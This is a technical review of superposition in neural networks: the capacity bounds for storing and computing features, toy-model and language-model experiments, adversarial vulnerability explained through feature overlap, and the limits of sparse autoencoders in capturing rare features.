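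(1 + 2R/Δ)^d.

A layer can't represent more combinations of features than it has distinguishable states, whatever decoder reads it. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes 1,468 bits, or about 0.36 bits per dimension, and specifying 370 takes 1.16 bits per dimension. If each dimension could take only two distinguishable values, it would hold at most one bit, so no decoder could identify more than about 313 active features.

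Language models commonly store each entry in 16 bits. At that precision, counting alone would allow about 7,800 on/off features at once, far more than any decoder in the table can handle. Rounding also has little effect on a simple readout. With 100 active features, a 1% error in every entry would add noise of about 0.0016 to each reading, compared with crosstalk of 0.16. Precision matters more for recovering exact strengths or very faint features, especially with a decoder that has removed most of the crosstalk.

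### The scarce resource is simultaneous activity

As with bundles, lengthening the list of features has a relatively small effect on how many can be active at once. If the list grows from a million features to a trillion while d stays at 4,096, that number falls from 26 to 15 when dot products must all be right in a typical case, and from about 370 to about 106 with basis pursuit. Doubling the number of active features, by contrast, takes about twice as many dimensions in a typical case, and nearly four times as many if a linear readout has to work for every combination.

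A feature takes up room in the activation vector only when it fires, so adding a million features that each fire on one input in a million raises the average number of active features per input by only one. Limited capacity therefore does little to keep rare concepts out of a network.

A longer list of features takes more space in the weights. Each feature needs a direction for writing and usually another for reading, and a million reading directions in 4,096 dimensions contain about four billion numbers. Some compression is possible. Jain shows that recording every overlap among m arbitrary directions to within ε takes on the order of m log(2 + ε²m)/ε² bits. For a million directions and ε = 0.1, that is roughly a thousand bits per direction, up to a constant factor. But Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with a few thousand neurons takes only a few thousand linear readings of its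 input, so the next layer must do something other than extract a million features one by one.

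## How many features can a network compute with?

The storage results ask whether a decoder can recover features that are already in the activation vector. A layer also has to produce new ones. If the vector contains "in French" and "about tennis", a later layer may need "French text about tennis". For on/off features, a single neuron can compute this combination, since

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation AND, and most of the theory concentrates on it. With one neuron per AND, d neurons produce only d new features. To produce more, the features have to share neurons, which researchers call *computation in superposition*.

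### What the weights have to specify

The weights have to specify every feature that a layer computes, however rarely it fires. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turned this requirement into a limit. Suppose that a network design must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending only on how we set its weights. Rearranging one list gives m′! different tasks. To find out which task a given network performs, we can switch on one pair of inputs at a time and note which output responds. The weights therefore contain the order of the list, which takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. A fixed number of layers with d × d weights each, and a fixed number of bits per weight, can hold only on the order of d² bits. So m′ can be at most on the order of

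d²/log d,

whereas the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

The argument still holds if the network gets 10% of the test inputs wrong. We can then tell apart at least (0.8m′)! lists, which lowers the required number of bits by only about a fifth. The same limit applies to a layer that only rearranges m features among their directions in an arbitrary order.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits, enough to specify an ordered list of about 12 million ANDs.

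### Measured storage per parameter

Trained models seem to store much less than 16 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter, even with 8-bit weights. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of factual knowledge that it can use in other tasks.

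Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained the models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything a model stored about it was memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, the matrix in the example holds 34 to 60 million bits, which cuts the longest arbitrary list of ANDs from 12 million to between 1.7 and 3 million. This ceiling is only rough, because both measurements are averages over whole models and count facts or random data, not features. A feature that depends on many inputs also takes more bits to specify than an AND of two, and the model has to store its facts in the same weights.

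Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research found in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) that parameters also limit how many small networks fit inside a large one. The number depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

### Sharing neurons between all pairs

Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Each neuron takes a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of those inputs are on. To read the AND of two particular features, we average the outputs of the neurons that take both as inputs.

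Suppose that there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons then read any given pair. If four features are active, the average readings are:

| Active members of the pair | Average reading |
|---|---|
| both | 1.10 |
| one | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.01 |

The errors come from neurons that happen to also read other active features. When one member of the pair is on, the reading typically varies by about 0.08 around its average, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for nearly every pair. Using one neuron per AND would take 5,000 times as many neurons for the 50 million pairs.

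For a fixed k, the number of neurons that guarantees an error below ε grows only as log⁸ m/ε². But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is already 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem can't be used to size a practical layer.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron has to read hundreds of them from overlapping directions, and the crosstalk adds up. In Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case, the network needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives a more cautious figure, m^(2/3).

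### Correcting errors between layers

A later layer has to compute with these slightly wrong readings, and the errors could grow exponentially with depth. It isn't enough for a threshold to separate "on" from "off" for each feature. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that thresholds separate perfectly, but no single layer can make their AND separable, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

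Their solution is to put a correction layer after each computing layer. Every feature gets a new random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. The correction layer then works as follows:

1. Read each feature from the old code.
2. For each active feature, add its signs, +1 or −1, to its neurons.
3. Round every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of a few ReLUs.

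Rounding removes any error smaller than ⅓. It fails when three or more active features push the same neuron above 2 or below −2, which is rare if k is small. With these rounding layers between steps, a network with d neurons per layer can run a circuit of about d^1.5 features through many steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on k. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

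Trained networks may do something similar. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on the small version of GPT-2 in which slight changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output. They consider this weak evidence for error correction.

In Hänni and colleagues' layer, each input has its own set of neurons, and the neurons shared by two inputs compute the AND of those inputs. Adler and Shavit instead give most outputs a random set of neurons, and both inputs write to that set. This creates less background activity when each input feeds only a few outputs. For inputs that feed many outputs, they assign the sets to inputs instead. The full construction computes any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons per layer, which nearly matches their lower limit. It makes no errors, so many copies can run in sequence. But it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing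 k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ alone is 10,240 for k = 10.

### Why the bounds do not conflict

If √m neurons are enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features, then d neurons can handle about d² features and make d⁴/2 ANDs readable. That looks impossible if the limit is d²/log d. Shi and colleagues reject the idea that the difference between approximate and exact answers explains this conflict, since a threshold of ½ turns any reading with an error below ½ into an exact answer.

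The tasks differ in how much the weights have to specify. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs, and specifying an arbitrary order for their ANDs takes 8.7 million bits. If the network can compute all the ANDs in any order, specifying the task takes no bits, because there is only one set of all pairs. Hänni and colleagues can therefore use random weights.

The neuron count doesn't include the weights that a later layer needs to read out particular ANDs. Each AND has its own readout direction, so a layer that uses a specific list of a million ANDs needs weights that select them, and those weights have to encode the list.

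| Task, with k fixed | Neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ |
| Make all pairs of m superposed features readable | √m, or about m′^(1/4) |
| Compute any chosen, ordered list of m′ ANDs | √m′ |
| Run a circuit of m features through many layers | m^(2/3) |

The d²/log d limit applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in the family. A trained language model computes one function, which may have regularities that make it much shorter to describe. Adler and Shavit suggest that training the same design on differently shuffled text might produce enough distinct functions to extend the limit to language models, but they don't prove it. Hänni and colleagues informally expect that a layer can store and compute with around d² features, which is 17 million for d = 4,096, and they recommend sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of about that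 size.

### Do small trained networks share neurons?

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Most inputs were zero at any one time, and the others were random numbers between −1 and 1.

An obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored input is positive half the time, and its square then averages ⅓, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of ⅙ when it is active. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is 0.083. The trained network did better, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that the network might not be computing in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend too little on sparsity.

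Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network carried its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a connection passed them around the neurons to the output. The directions overlapped slightly, so a little of every input leaked into the other outputs, and the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling the leaks. In effect, the task was to compute

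ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. A network trained with the mixing term also fell back to that solution's loss as soon as they continued its training without the term. They didn't fully explain the original network, though. Weights built from M alone beat 0.083 but not the trained network.

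Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, their network still learned half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. This is because one error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as 25 errors of 0.2, but 25 times as much to the fourth-power loss, which therefore favors many small errors over a few large ones. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

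In this network, each input activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether each input's set of neurons acts as a code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation strengths that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. The strongest output was always the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers: a weight for neurons in the code, a weight for the others and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution. The active outputs are about 81% of the correct value, because shrinking them also reduces the crosstalk into the inactive ones.

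So a small network can learn to compute in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss and the task. The usual training objective for language models is closer to the one in Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) than to squared or fourth-power error. Gibson trained a small network to assign equal probabilities to a few chosen tokens from a large vocabulary. The network also learned shared binary codes, and its occasional errors resembled the false positives of a Bloom filter. Gibson could only partly explain the mechanism and says there is no evidence that language models use it. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026), a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly matched a hand-built mechanism.

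### Readable functions that the network may not use

For the all-pairs task, training found a different kind of sharing from the one in Hänni and colleagues' design. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained 1,000 neurons on the 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. Each neuron read every input, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

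| Active inputs | A: weights 0.1, 0.1 | B: 0.1, −0.25 | C: −0.25, 0.1 | D: −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A − B − C + D) is 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, so it computes the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over hundreds of neurons reduces it. A similar pattern emerged when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout.

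Hänni and colleagues prove that random weights are enough to detect when two inputs are both on. Suppose each weight comes from a standard normal distribution, and the neurons are split into two groups by whether their weights for the two inputs have the same sign. If only one input is on, both groups have an average output of 0.40. If both are on, neurons with matching signs average 0.80, because their inputs reinforce each other, while the rest average 0.33. The difference between the averages is therefore 0.47 when both inputs are on and about 0 otherwise. With 1,000 neurons, random variation in this difference is only about 0.04.

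A probe could thus detect "French text about tennis" in a network that has never learned anything about the combination. The same goes for "French or about tennis, but not both". Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers can train probes for such arbitrary either-or combinations in language models. In Newgas's circuit, reading an either-or combination requires weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a single input, so training a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to produce one that reads the simpler feature.

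Hänni and colleagues extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, because a latent that accounts for much of the variation in the activations may still play no part in the network's later computation. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

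## What do measurements on trained networks show about interference?

The capacity figures for a single layer came from random directions, but training produces directions that lower a loss. These could overlap less than random directions, or overlap more in places. To check, researchers need to know which features a network stores and along which directions. So far they have mostly been able to do this only in small networks whose features they supply themselves.

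### From dedicated to shared dimensions

Elhage and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work builds on. The input is a list of m feature values, each of which is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a vector h with only d entries, then estimates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. The columns of W are the feature directions, so experimenters can read them off after training. The loss is the squared error, weighted for each feature by an importance that the experimenters choose.

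With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on p. When the features were dense, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At p = 0.2, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

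As before, the ReLU removes negative crosstalk. A slightly negative offset does the same for small positive crosstalk.

The switch between arrangements is abrupt. Take the earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension, and suppose that errors on feature 2 count I times as much as errors on feature 1. The network has three options:

- Ignore feature 2, at an average loss of Ip.
- Ignore feature 1, at an average loss of p.
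- Store both in opposite directions, at an average loss of (1 + I)p².

For p = 0.1, sharing is best when I is between 1/9 and 9. As I rises past 1/9, the best option switches abruptly from giving feature 2 no direction to giving it one of full length. For p = 0.01, the range widens to between 1/99 and 99. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained networks, with similarly sharp boundaries.

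### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups. Directions in different groups were perpendicular, and within a group they formed a regular shape. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe such arrangements by the *capacity* of each feature, which is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

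Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The sum runs over all features j, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d.

In a regular pentagon, a direction of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two. The squares add up to 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 0.4. Five of these make 2, the number of dimensions. The other shapes work the same way:

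| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Random directions also use nearly all the available capacity. For a million of them in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps for each feature add up to about 245, so each feature has a capacity of 0.0041 and the total is about 4,080. A feature in a pentagon gets all of its crosstalk from four others, whereas a feature in the random code gets a little from nearly every other feature. Elhage and colleagues thought that the shapes seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of their toy model.

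### Features that are worth little to the loss

Scherlis and colleagues explain why some features get a whole dimension and others get none. Training gives a feature more capacity as long as this lowers the loss more than giving the same capacity to another feature would. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if added capacity still lowers the loss by more than this amount as the feature reaches a full dimension. The network drops a feature if even the first small amount of capacity would lower the loss by less.

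They solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, where feature i has weight vᵢ. If every feature fires with probability p, at random strengths, the network gives each feature with a weight above some level λ its own dimension and ignores features with weights below 2λ/(K − 1), where K = 9/(5p) measures how sparse the features are. This lower cutoff is 12% of λ at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01, so the network ignores fewer features when they are sparser.

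A feature reduces the loss by roughly its frequency times the error it prevents each time it occurs. A feature that occurs on one input in a million can therefore reduce the loss as much as one that is a thousand times more common but prevents an error a thousandth of the size. The first features a network drops are those that are rare and also prevent little error when they occur.

Rarity alone has a less predictable effect. In the example with two features in one dimension, let feature 1 fire with probability p₁ and feature 2 with probability p₂. Ignoring feature 2 adds Ip₂ to the loss, and sharing the dimension adds (1 + I)p₁p₂. Both are proportional to p₂, so which is smaller doesn't depend on how rare feature 2 is. But when Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and stored the other four as opposite pairs. This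 is probably because neighbours in a pentagon have a positive overlap. Whenever a neighbour fires, the rare feature's reading rises, so keeping the rare feature adds to the loss even on inputs where it is absent.

A wide layer has much smaller overlaps, but many more features are active at once. In the earlier layer of 4,096 dimensions, with 100 of a million features active, a threshold of 0.5 would produce almost 700 false readings for every real one when a feature occurs on one input in a million. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces false readings to about one input in six million, but the readout then misses a tenth of the cases where the feature is at full strength and nearly all of those where it is at half strength. A layer can therefore have room for a rare feature that a simple readout can detect only when it is strong.

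### Overlaps that help

These calculations treat features as independent. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that often fired together tended to get perpendicular directions. When a network had two sets of ten such features and only ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most overlaps were between features from different sets. Training thus made the combinations of active features that interfere most rare. When there were too few dimensions for this, the networks placed correlated features side by side or merged them into one.

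Networks trained on text seem to place related words side by side. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on word lists from 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, compressing 10,000 common words into between a few hundred and a thousand dimensions. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular. For uncorrelated features, the average R² cannot exceed d/m, the ratio of dimensions to features, which is 0.1 for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

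This works because a few underlying patterns account for much of the variation in which words appear. A network can store these patterns instead of the individual words, so its reading of each word draws on the words that usually accompany it. Storing the patterns also takes smaller weights. The squared weights must add up to about m to store m separate features at full strength, but only to d to store d patterns. Clusters were accordingly clearest in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data.

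The network used context and filtering together to recover the word "Beatles", which was too rare to get anything close to its own dimension. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly recovered it. In real passages its R² was above 0.5, because the names of the band members and other related words raised its reading. For 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network recovered the word better with its context than without. The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false readings in similar passages that didn't mention the band.

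In Prieto and colleagues' network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. That apparently leaves more than half of the vocabulary below the cutoff. A rare concept stored like "Beatles" would be easy to read in its usual context and hard to read elsewhere. However, the network is far simpler than a language model and has no later layers that could use context in other ways.

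### Does interference explain why wider models do better?

Superposition may be part of the reason language models improve steadily as they grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks on features with unequal frequencies and used weight decay to control how many features the networks stored. With strong decay, the networks stored only the most common features. The loss then depended on the combined frequency of the dropped features, so how fast it fell as the networks got wider depended on the data.

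When the networks stored every feature, the loss came mainly from squared overlaps, which average about 1/d for a network of width d, so doubling the width halved the loss. This held for many frequency distributions, but the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Roughly the d²/2 most common features had small overlaps, which were mostly more even in size than those of random directions. The network gave the remaining, rarer features directions with much larger overlaps. For d = 4,096, d²/2 is about 8.4 million, so if the pattern holds at that size, a language model might have room for millions of features before any have these larger overlaps.

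Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also fitted the models' losses on four datasets with the formula

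loss = C/dᵃ + constant,

using a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1 but about two error bars below it.

The comparison of overlaps covers only the output layer, because researchers know both the features and their directions there. Nobody has a complete list of the features that hidden layers represent, such as the subject of a text or the tone of a reply. The fitted loss, however, depends on the whole model. Deeper models also process text better, and model builders usually increase depth and width together, so researchers can't use the exponent to separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. As with the overlap floor, random directions would match the 1/d pattern just as well.

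### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Superposition offers a natural explanation. If each feature had its own dimension, only a change to that feature would affect its reading. When features overlap, an attacker can slightly change all the others at once, choosing the direction of each change so that their effects on the reading add up. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this can shift a reading √245 times (almost 16 times) as much as making the same total change to the feature alone. Natural inputs almost never contain such a combination.

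In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as the number of features per dimension grew. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability. Training the networks on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension.

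In a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust training affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in such a network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But robust training could also make a network discard fine detail in the images, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if superposition stayed the same.

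Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, needed no stand-in because they studied the classes that a network chooses between, whose directions are in its final weights. In small networks with more classes than dimensions, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

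The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on uncorrelated classes each arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to occur together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In larger image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues checked whether the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had a two-dimensional layer for ten classes, and 0.16 when that layer had ten dimensions. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, weight decay reduced superposition by making them drop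 rare features, but a classifier needs to represent all ten of its classes, so it has to fit them into the remaining dimensions.

Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues stress that it isn't necessary. In the roomier classifiers, the low correlations suggest that overlaps between classes explain little about attacks, though overlaps in earlier layers might still contribute.

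Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, contradict the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly a network's activity is spread over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If latent i accounts for a share sᵢ of all activity, the number of *effective features* is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ.

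A hundred equally active latents give F = 100. If one latent accounts for half the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, F is about 20.

Adversarial training raised this number by up to 100% in networks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% in networks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 had to distinguish the many classes of ImageNet, a hard task for a fairly small network, so a reduction there would fit this pattern. The two measures also differ, because F can rise when a network spreads its activity more evenly, even if the overlaps between its features stay the same.

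### Why nobody has counted the features

Nobody has counted the features in any layer of a large language model, so m is unknown. The capacity results give an upper limit on how many features a layer could store, but it may store far fewer.

One obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Another is that any estimate of the features depends on the method.

The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder could be higher or lower than the number of features in the network it is trained on. Researchers have extracted millions of latents from models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, but they choose the number of latents before training the autoencoder. Some latents may never fire, several may split one feature between them, and some features may have no latent. Counting only the latents that people can interpret doesn't establish the number of features either. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders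 whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Bereska and colleagues compare counting features to measuring a coastline, whose length appears to grow as the ruler gets shorter. In a small network with a known task, when the autoencoder had a strong enough penalty on activity, their count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. They recommend using the count only to compare networks measured in the same way.

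In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active, but the effective number of features was 5,600. The formula for the effective number is designed to give little weight to latents that rarely fire, so it is unsuitable for counting rare features. Adding a feature that accounts for a millionth of all activity there would raise the effective number by only about 0.03.

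## How rare can a feature be before a sparse autoencoder misses it?

In hyperdimensional computing, whoever reads a bundle already has the codebook, so a symbol's rarity doesn't matter. Researchers studying a trained network have to learn the codebook from examples, so a feature's frequency p matters in two ways. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them to the features that most reduce the autoencoder's loss. The training data also has to contain enough examples of a feature for the autoencoder to learn its direction.

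### What a missing feature costs

Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and fires with strength a on a fraction p of inputs. If the autoencoder has no latent for it, the reconstruction is off by a vector of length a whenever the feature fires. That adds a² to the squared error on those inputs, or pa² averaged over all inputs.

A latent for the feature removes most of this cost, but not all of it. The standard training loss also charges a penalty of λ per unit of latent activity, to keep the number of active latents small. If the latent outputs z, the feature's total cost when it fires is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Compared with having no latent, this saves an average of

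p(a − λ/2)².

Giving a latent to a feature weaker than λ/2 therefore doesn't reduce the loss, however common the feature is. For much stronger features, the reduction is close to pa², so an autoencoder with N latents gets the lowest loss by giving them to the N features with the largest values of pa². A feature with a tenth of the normal strength has to be 100 times as common to reduce the loss by the same amount.

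Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that when all features are equally strong, the latents represent the N most common ones. This agrees with the order that Peng and colleagues proved. Both the general formula and this special case assume that feature directions are perpendicular and that each latent represents one feature, so they are only approximations for features in superposition.

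The saving also doesn't depend on what the network uses a feature for, so a feature that decides the network's answer gets low priority if it adds only a short vector to the activations.

### How many latents a rarer feature needs

The rarest feature a sparse autoencoder can capture depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common features to rare ones. If all features are equally strong and the i-th most common one has a frequency proportional to i^(−s), a dictionary of N latents captures features down to a frequency proportional to N^(−s). Capturing features that are r times rarer then takes r^(1/s) times as many latents.

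| Exponent s | Latents needed for features 10 times rarer | For features 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 times as many | 100 times |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.74 | 22 times | 11,000 times |

If a million latents are just enough to capture features that fire on one token in a million, then capturing features that fire on one token in a billion takes 100 million latents when the exponent s is 1.5, and a billion latents under Zipf's law, where s is 1. A lower exponent requires more latents because there are more features at each level of rarity.

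Nobody knows the true exponent, s. Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one of 32,000. They infer that s is between about 1.5 and 1.7, which treats the measured slope as s − 1. But in their own formula the slope is s itself, so the data suggest a much flatter distribution. Latents may not correspond to features one to one, though.

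### How many examples training provides

If a feature fires once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder trained on 10 billion tokens gets about ten examples of it. That isn't much to learn from, because each of those activation vectors also contains all the other active features.

Take the earlier layer with 100 active features of equal strength in random directions. Suppose that someone pointed out the n examples containing the rare feature and the autoencoder only had to average them. After subtracting the overall average, the other features would leave noise with a length of about √(100/n), and the cosine similarity between the result and the true direction would be

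1/√(1 + 100/n).

With ten examples, that is 0.3. Reaching 0.8 takes about 180 examples, or 180 billion tokens. If the autoencoder had already learned enough of the other features to remove three quarters of the noise variance, about 44 examples would be enough.

In practice nobody points out which examples contain a feature, and a latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. Some latents stop firing and, in the standard design, are never updated again. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that these *dead* latents are not just a result of limited data. They trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. Few latents died when the directions were independent, but when the directions overlapped strongly, with an expected cosine of 0.9, a standard design lost more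 than 95% of its latents and their own design lost about 41%. Real features probably overlap much less, but the result means that adding latents doesn't guarantee a matching increase in the number of features found.

### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurements come from May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. (Some of the latents they found were relevant to safety.)

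To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

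Templeton and colleagues repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Whether a dictionary included a concept depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so that frequency was a little under one token in 12 million. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three dictionaries' curves of inclusion against frequency nearly coincided.

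On this evidence, a concept ten times rarer needs about ten times as many latents, as it would under Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need on the order of a billion live latents. If each feature also requires a fixed number of examples, training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute.

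Word counts are an imperfect measure of how often a concept appears, since "lead" usually doesn't mean the metal. The autoencoders were also trained on nearly the same mix of text as the model, so the experiment can't distinguish concepts the autoencoder missed from concepts the model itself represents weakly. Earlier calculations suggest that both can happen, because training with weight decay can leave rare patterns weaker.

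The number of live latents is uncertain too. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were counted as dead because they didn't fire on any of 10 million sample tokens. But a latent that fires on average once every 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, so some of these "dead" latents may have represented rare features.

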